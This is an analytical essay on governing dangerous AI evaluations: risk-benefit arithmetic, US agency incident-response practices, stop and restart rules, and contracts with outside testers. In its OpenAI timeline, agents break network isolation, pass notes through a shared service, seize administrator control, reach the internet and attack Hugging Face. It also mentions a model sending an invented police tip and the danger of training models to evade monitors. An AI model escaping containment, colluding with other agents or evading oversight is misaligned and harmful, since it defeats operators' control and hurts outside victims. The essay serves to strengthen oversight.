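METR adopted a principle that covers part of this gap when it was still called ARC Evals. It committed to imposing risks on society only when they are small compared with the risks AI developers impose, and when they bring commensurate benefits.

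The comparison with developers is a poor limit on its own because it allows riskier tests as developers become more reckless. A test with a 0.01% chance of causing some disaster is ten times safer than developers' work if that work carries a 0.1% chance, but if their risk rises to 10%, a test with a 1% chance is also ten times safer. The main limit therefore has to be the requirement that a test's benefit be commensurate with its risk. This requirement matters even more when a developer tests its own model, since the developer could otherwise make any test look safe by pointing to something worse it was doing.

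ARC Evals appointed its Catastrophic Risk Oversight Committee to advise on the decisions with the highest potential for catastrophic damage, but kept primary responsibility for the risks. The committee can criticise decisions publicly but can't overrule them. This division is sensible because an adviser who can speak publicly is hard to ignore, and the organisation can't blame the committee for its own choices. The arrangement works only if the committee hears about a test before it starts.

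METR's website still carried the statement in December 2025, under the organisation's old name, but it is unclear whether the committee still exists. Anyone judging a METR test plan should ask who reviews it now, and not count the committee as a working safeguard.

### Weighing the benefit against the risk

Suppose a developer plans to release a model, and the harm is a break-in that exposes the private messages of 1,000 people. Releasing the model without the test carries a 2% chance of this harm. The test would lead the developer to add safeguards that prevent 60% of such cases, but the test itself carries a 0.05% chance of an equal harm.

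Benefit: 2% × 60% = 1.2%

Benefit ÷ risk: 1.2% ÷ 0.05% = 24

The test would cut the total risk from 2% to about 0.85% (0.8% from deployment and 0.05% from the test itself). It would reduce the total risk as long as it averted more than 2.5% of cases, so the team would have good reason to go ahead even if the 60% estimate were much too high.

The 60% depends on both the test and the developer's response to the result. Perhaps the test detects the danger in 80% of cases, and the developer responds well enough in 75% of those. If a launch date is so close that the developer would respond well enough in only 10% of those, the test averts the harm in only 8% of cases, and the benefit falls to about three times the risk.

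The estimate of test risk can also be wrong. If there is a 1 in 20 chance that the team has misunderstood its sandbox, and the risk in that case is 5%, the overall risk of the test is 0.05% × 0.95 + 5% × 0.05, or about 0.3%. The benefit is then only four times the risk.

The answer changes more sharply if another test would tell the developer nearly as much. Suppose the team could use simulated targets, with a 0.001% chance of the harm:

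| Effect of the simulated test | Extra benefit of the original test | Extra risk of the original test | Extra benefit ÷ extra risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averts 30% of cases | 0.6% | 0.049% | About 12 |
| Averts 55% of cases | 0.1% | 0.049% | About 2 |
| Averts 60% of cases | None | 0.049% | 0 |

In the last row, the original test's benefit over no test is still 24 times its risk, but the developer should not run it. The ratio shows only that the test is better than no test. If the developer isn't sure how much the simulation would reveal, it can run the simulation first and then decide whether reducing the remaining uncertainty is worth the extra risk.

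The calculation also assumes that the developer would release the model without a test. If it would otherwise withhold the model, the test averts no risk. A reassuring score might even lead to a release that carries its own risk, and the test would have contributed to that risk. There may be good reasons to release the model, but the developer has to weigh them openly and not count the 1.2% as risk averted.

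Consent matters because the people who gain from the test may not be the people it endangers. If the 1,000 people are employees who volunteered, the ratio of 24 is a strong argument for running the test. If they are members of the public who also face the deployment risk, the test still more than halves their total risk. Nobody has asked them for their consent, but they would probably give it.

The argument is much weaker if the test endangers people whom the deployment would never have affected, such as the customers of a small company whose name resembles that of a fictional target. Their risk rises from zero to 0.05%, and they get nothing in return. If the executive counted harm to them ten times as heavily, the ratio would fall to 2.4, and at 24 times the test would only break even. But no calculation can determine the right multiplier, and a company under pressure to release a model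 is poorly suited to choose one. It is better to change the test so that it can't reach these people, for example by replacing the live internet with a recording. If the team can't do that, the plan should go to outside reviewers, however good the ratio is.

### What the US agencies recommend

On 16 October 2026, the US agencies NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, a set of ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable AI agents on long tasks with limited human supervision. The document uses the term "super intelligence" for these systems. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, a recent executive order tells federal agencies to use that term in place of "artificial intelligence", so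 the practices apply to models that already exist.

The ten practices follow an incident from beginning to end:

| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | Build technical controls; get the organisation and its staff ready to respond |
| Detect | Monitor for unexpected activity; test and protect the monitors |
| Respond | Keep and analyse evidence; shut down undesired activity |
| Recover | Verify and strengthen containment before restarting |
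| Report | Coordinate with affected parties; notify the government; inform the public |

The agencies define a control incident as one in which agents take significant actions without instructions and compromise the limits the operator set. It counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. A near miss falls short of this but carries a foreseeable or imminent risk of it. Under these definitions, an agent's failed attempt to get past OpenAI's network limits on 8 May was probably a near miss. The theft of METR's key was neither, because a person stole it and no agent was involved.

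The agencies want a structured risk assessment before a training run, evaluation or deployment. The Vanguard USA reports that the organisation should start or resume this work only if its senior leadership is satisfied with the risk. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, a law firm's summary, adds that one assessment can cover several runs. This is practical because leaders could not approve 2,000 runs separately. But leaders can be "satisfied" after a short conversation, so the developer still needs a written record of their approval, with an expiry date and a list of changes that void it.

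An organisation should have a shutdown policy for failed controls and for monitors that stop working or show signs of tampering, as well as for an agent's bad behaviour. It should automatically end the affected runs, pause similar agents and investigate whether they were involved. Pausing similar agents is important because the runs in a test often share a fault.

Before restarting tests after an incident, the organisation should rebuild its systems from verified copies and patch or report the flaws the agents used. It should then check that the monitors, logs, network limits and shutdown mechanism work, and that the new controls would have caught the incident, for instance by replaying what the agents did. Finally, it should document the decision to resume and the residual risk it has accepted.

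If engineers respond to an incident during training by rewarding the model for runs that the monitor does not flag, they may teach it to evade the monitor. The agencies therefore want recovery procedures that neither reinforce the original behaviour nor make future misbehaviour harder to detect.

They also ask organisations to set criteria for near misses and to report them voluntarily to specialist centres at NIST and the NSA. The reports should concentrate on what the agents did without permission and why, not only on which systems they compromised. The agencies list a common scale for incident severity as future work, so for now each developer has to write its own.

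### Writing stop and restart rules

A stop rule should describe something that a person or program can observe. "Stop if the agents behave dangerously" would leave the operator of a cyber test to decide, at three in the morning, which attacks are the dangerous ones. The invented test could use these rules:

| Observation | What stops | Who stops it |
|---|---|---|
| A machine connects to any outside address except the model's. | All runs | The network monitor, automatically |
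| One run reads a file or message that another run left. | All runs that can reach the place where it was left | The operator, within five minutes |
| The monitor or the logging fails. | All runs | The scheduling program, automatically |
| An agent writes a program that copies itself between machines. | All runs | The operator, within five minutes |
| An alert has no clear explanation. | The affected run at once, and all runs if the alert is still unexplained after 30 minutes | The operator |

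The last rule resembles one OpenAI introduced after the July incident. The company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor detecting concerning activity. For the most severe alerts, it pages teams that are expected to pause the activity if they can't conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Staff no longer have to prove that something is wrong before they stop a test. OpenAI is also working on ending evaluations automatically if nobody answers the page.

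The two half-hours add up to an hour, which is still a long time in a large test. If 100 agents each act every 20 seconds, they take 18,000 actions in that hour. The team should therefore use an automatic stop for an open network connection.

Stopping too readily also causes problems. If the invented test had 18 false alarms a day and paused all runs for 30 minutes after each one, it would be paused for nine hours a day. Staff would soon dismiss alerts without reading them. A commenter replying to Christiano in 2023 listed a related danger, that if testers raise false alarms too often, people won't believe them when a model crosses a real threshold. The last rule in the table limits this problem by pausing only one run while somebody investigates.

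It should be easy to stop a test and harder to restart it. Anyone on duty can stop it, but a restart needs a new acceptance, because the team has learned something that the executive didn't know when signing the old one. For the invented test, the conditions could be:

- An engineer has written down how the event happened, including anything that the team still can't explain.
- The team has searched all other runs for the same behaviour.
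- The team has told the people and companies affected.
- The same model has worked on the same kind of task for two days on the repaired system, with ten agents, a person watching, and a second barrier between the system and the internet.
- The executive who accepted the original risk, or someone more senior, has signed again.

The fourth condition requires the most resources and is the one a hurried team is most likely to drop. It matters because engineers usually repair the flaw they know about, while an agent may look for another.

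### OpenAI's warnings, from May to July

OpenAI's technical report gives enough dates to test these rules against a real sequence of decisions.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 8 to 13 May | An agent in a training run tried to get past the network limits through a shared software service. Others then used the service to leave one another notes. | The report mentions no response at the time. |
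| 26 May | Agents reached the internet through the service. | Around this time, an internal team noticed some of the notes and the forbidden internet access. |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert about scanning inside the research network. | Responders traced it to an ExploitGym evaluation and found that the agents were using the service as a message board. On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop. |
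| 5 July | The overloaded service had failed the night before, and monitoring raised an alert. | Responders found that agents had gained administrator control of the service. They took it offline and revoked the agents' credentials. |
| 7 July | OpenAI had rebuilt the service. | Cyber evaluations resumed. |
| 8 July | Agents reached the internet again. | Nobody noticed. |
| 19 July | A security tool raised an alert about unusual activity. | Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs about five and a half hours later. |
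| 20 July | OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. | It recognised that its agents had probably carried out the attack, and told Hugging Face. |

OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. A fair judgment of its decisions depends on which rules it could have written before it knew about Hugging Face. It could have required a test to stop when supposedly isolated agents communicated, without foreseeing this particular way of leaving notes, because isolation was already part of the design.

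That rule would have stopped the evaluation on 27 June, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face began. Responders already knew about the message board, so stopping the evaluation would not have required detecting anything new. They would probably then have found the administrator accounts, which agents had created the day before and OpenAI discovered only after the service failed.

Stopping earlier might still not have prevented the attack. OpenAI did shut the service down on 5 July, but agents found another way out within about a day of the evaluations resuming. If the company had stopped on 27 June, repaired the known flaw and resumed two days later, much the same thing could have happened in early July.

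A restart rule would probably have made more difference. The agents reached the internet so soon after the evaluations resumed that a two-day trial, with somebody watching the outgoing traffic, would have had a good chance of catching them. Before that, on 6 July, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service had failed. OpenAI includes them in its later timeline, and a team looking for such attempts could have seen them at the time. The trial could still have failed, for example if ten agents had taken longer to find the flaw than hundreds did.

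A rule requiring the approver's signature might also have helped bring information together. OpenAI states that when the company rebuilt the service, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not grasp that the message board existed or that the agents' communication was significant. Yet responders had identified the message board eight days earlier. Someone who had to write down the cause for an executive to sign would have had a reason to collect what different teams already knew.

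The signs in May are harder to judge. They came from training runs, so a stop rule written for one evaluation would not have applied to them. The shared service linked the events of May and July, so its owner should have had the power to stop anything that used it, and every team should have had to report odd behaviour to that owner.

We also risk judging the on-call staff of 27 June by the one alert that turned out to matter. Scanning is normal in a hacking test, and OpenAI doesn't report how many similar alerts were harmless. Suppose that only 1 in 50 led to anything serious. Pausing for a day after each alert would then add 50 days of delay for every serious event caught. That much delay seems reasonable when agents have already broken their isolation, but not for every scanning alert. This is another reason to base the rule on broken isolation, which is rarer and easier to recognise.

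The evidence for a faster stop on 19 July is clearer. Under OpenAI's new 30-minute rule, a pause would have been due by about 12:35 UTC, but responders began stopping the runs at 17:37. In between, the agents stole more credentials and took control of more machines. The responders did not know at first which evaluation had caused the alert, so they may not have known what to pause. OpenAI is now building tools that can halt runs by agent, task or type of work. Until a team has such tools, it should stop everything that could have caused the alert.

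### Contracts with outside testers

When a contractor runs the test, both companies need the same stop and restart rules. The contract for the invented test should give the operator the power to stop all runs, as row 6 of the register requires, and should require signatures from both companies before a restart. It should also name the person at each company who checks the network.

Contracts often require a tester to tell a customer only about problems in that customer's own engagement. SC Media argues that this is too narrow, because a fault found while working for one customer may have affected others. The tester should have to notify every customer whose runs passed through the faulty system. The notice should list the affected runs and their dates, the control that failed, any outside network activity, and the evidence still missing.

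SC Media also wants customers to have the right to ask whether a newly discovered fault affected their past runs. The tester can answer only if it has kept its logs and a dated record of each run. A customer that waits until after an incident to ask may find the logs have been deleted. In the invented test, the transcripts and network logs are kept for two years, so the right to ask should also last two years.

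### Who must be told

The agencies advise organisations to notify everyone whose systems the agents compromised or exploited, including those that were only a step towards another target. Organisations should also share timelines and transcripts with the people responding to the incident elsewhere. Notifying others can also help the company that sends the notice. On 20 July OpenAI told Hugging Face which credentials it had found, and Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after the attack. The exchange helped show that both companies were investigating the same event.

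TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, by an executive at the security company Mitiga, objects that the practices are written for AI developers and leave out the outsiders who get hurt. The objection is only partly fair, since the agencies ask developers to notify affected parties and give outsiders a way to report incidents. But the practices offer little to help a company that has never trained a model recognise that somebody else's agent is inside its systems.

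The delays TechRadar lists are a stronger criticism. One of Anthropic's models sent an invented tip to the Philadelphia police, and this went undetected for 72 days. OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after a breach there, and Google took roughly four months to confirm a breach involving its Gemini model.

Legal deadlines would shorten only part of such delays. Some incidents already fall under ordinary cybersecurity reporting laws, and the Vanguard USA mentions a US Senate bill that would make large AI suppliers to the Pentagon report security incidents within 72 hours. If the 72 hours run from discovery, the deadline would not have shortened the 72 days in which Anthropic didn't know about the tip. A test plan therefore needs a deadline for checking for incidents as well as one for reporting them. For example, the contractor could review each day's outside connections by the following evening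 and notify anyone affected within 24 hours of finding a likely break-in, even if it doesn't yet know the cause.

### Who pays for the harm

The two companies can divide the cost of an accident in their contract by including an indemnity, which is a promise by one company to cover another's losses. If the contractor has promised to cover up to $1 million and a break-in costs a stranger $3 million, the developer may have to pay the rest. The contract doesn't limit whom the stranger can sue, because the stranger never signed it. That depends on the law where the harm happened and on whether each company took reasonable care.

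The National Law Review expects the agencies' practices to become a benchmark for what is reasonable, even though they are voluntary and explicitly not legal guidance. It also expects the definitions of control incidents and near misses to appear in contracts, insurance questionnaires and lawsuits. A developer that restarted a test without checking its shutdown mechanism could then find it harder to argue that it had been careful.

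The same article recommends that companies run their investigations under a lawyer's direction where appropriate, so they can keep some findings out of court. This could conflict with the agencies' advice to share timelines and lessons, but a company can do both. OpenAI's outside lawyers hired experts for its investigation, and the company still published a detailed report.

A signed acceptance proves that the company knew about the risk, which may worry lawyers, but it can also show that the company looked for safer alternatives and set limits. The developer could make the acceptance fairer to outsiders by promising in it to pay their clean-up costs first and settle with the contractor afterwards. The executive would then have to consider those costs before signing, and victims would not have to wait for the two companies to agree on who was at fault.
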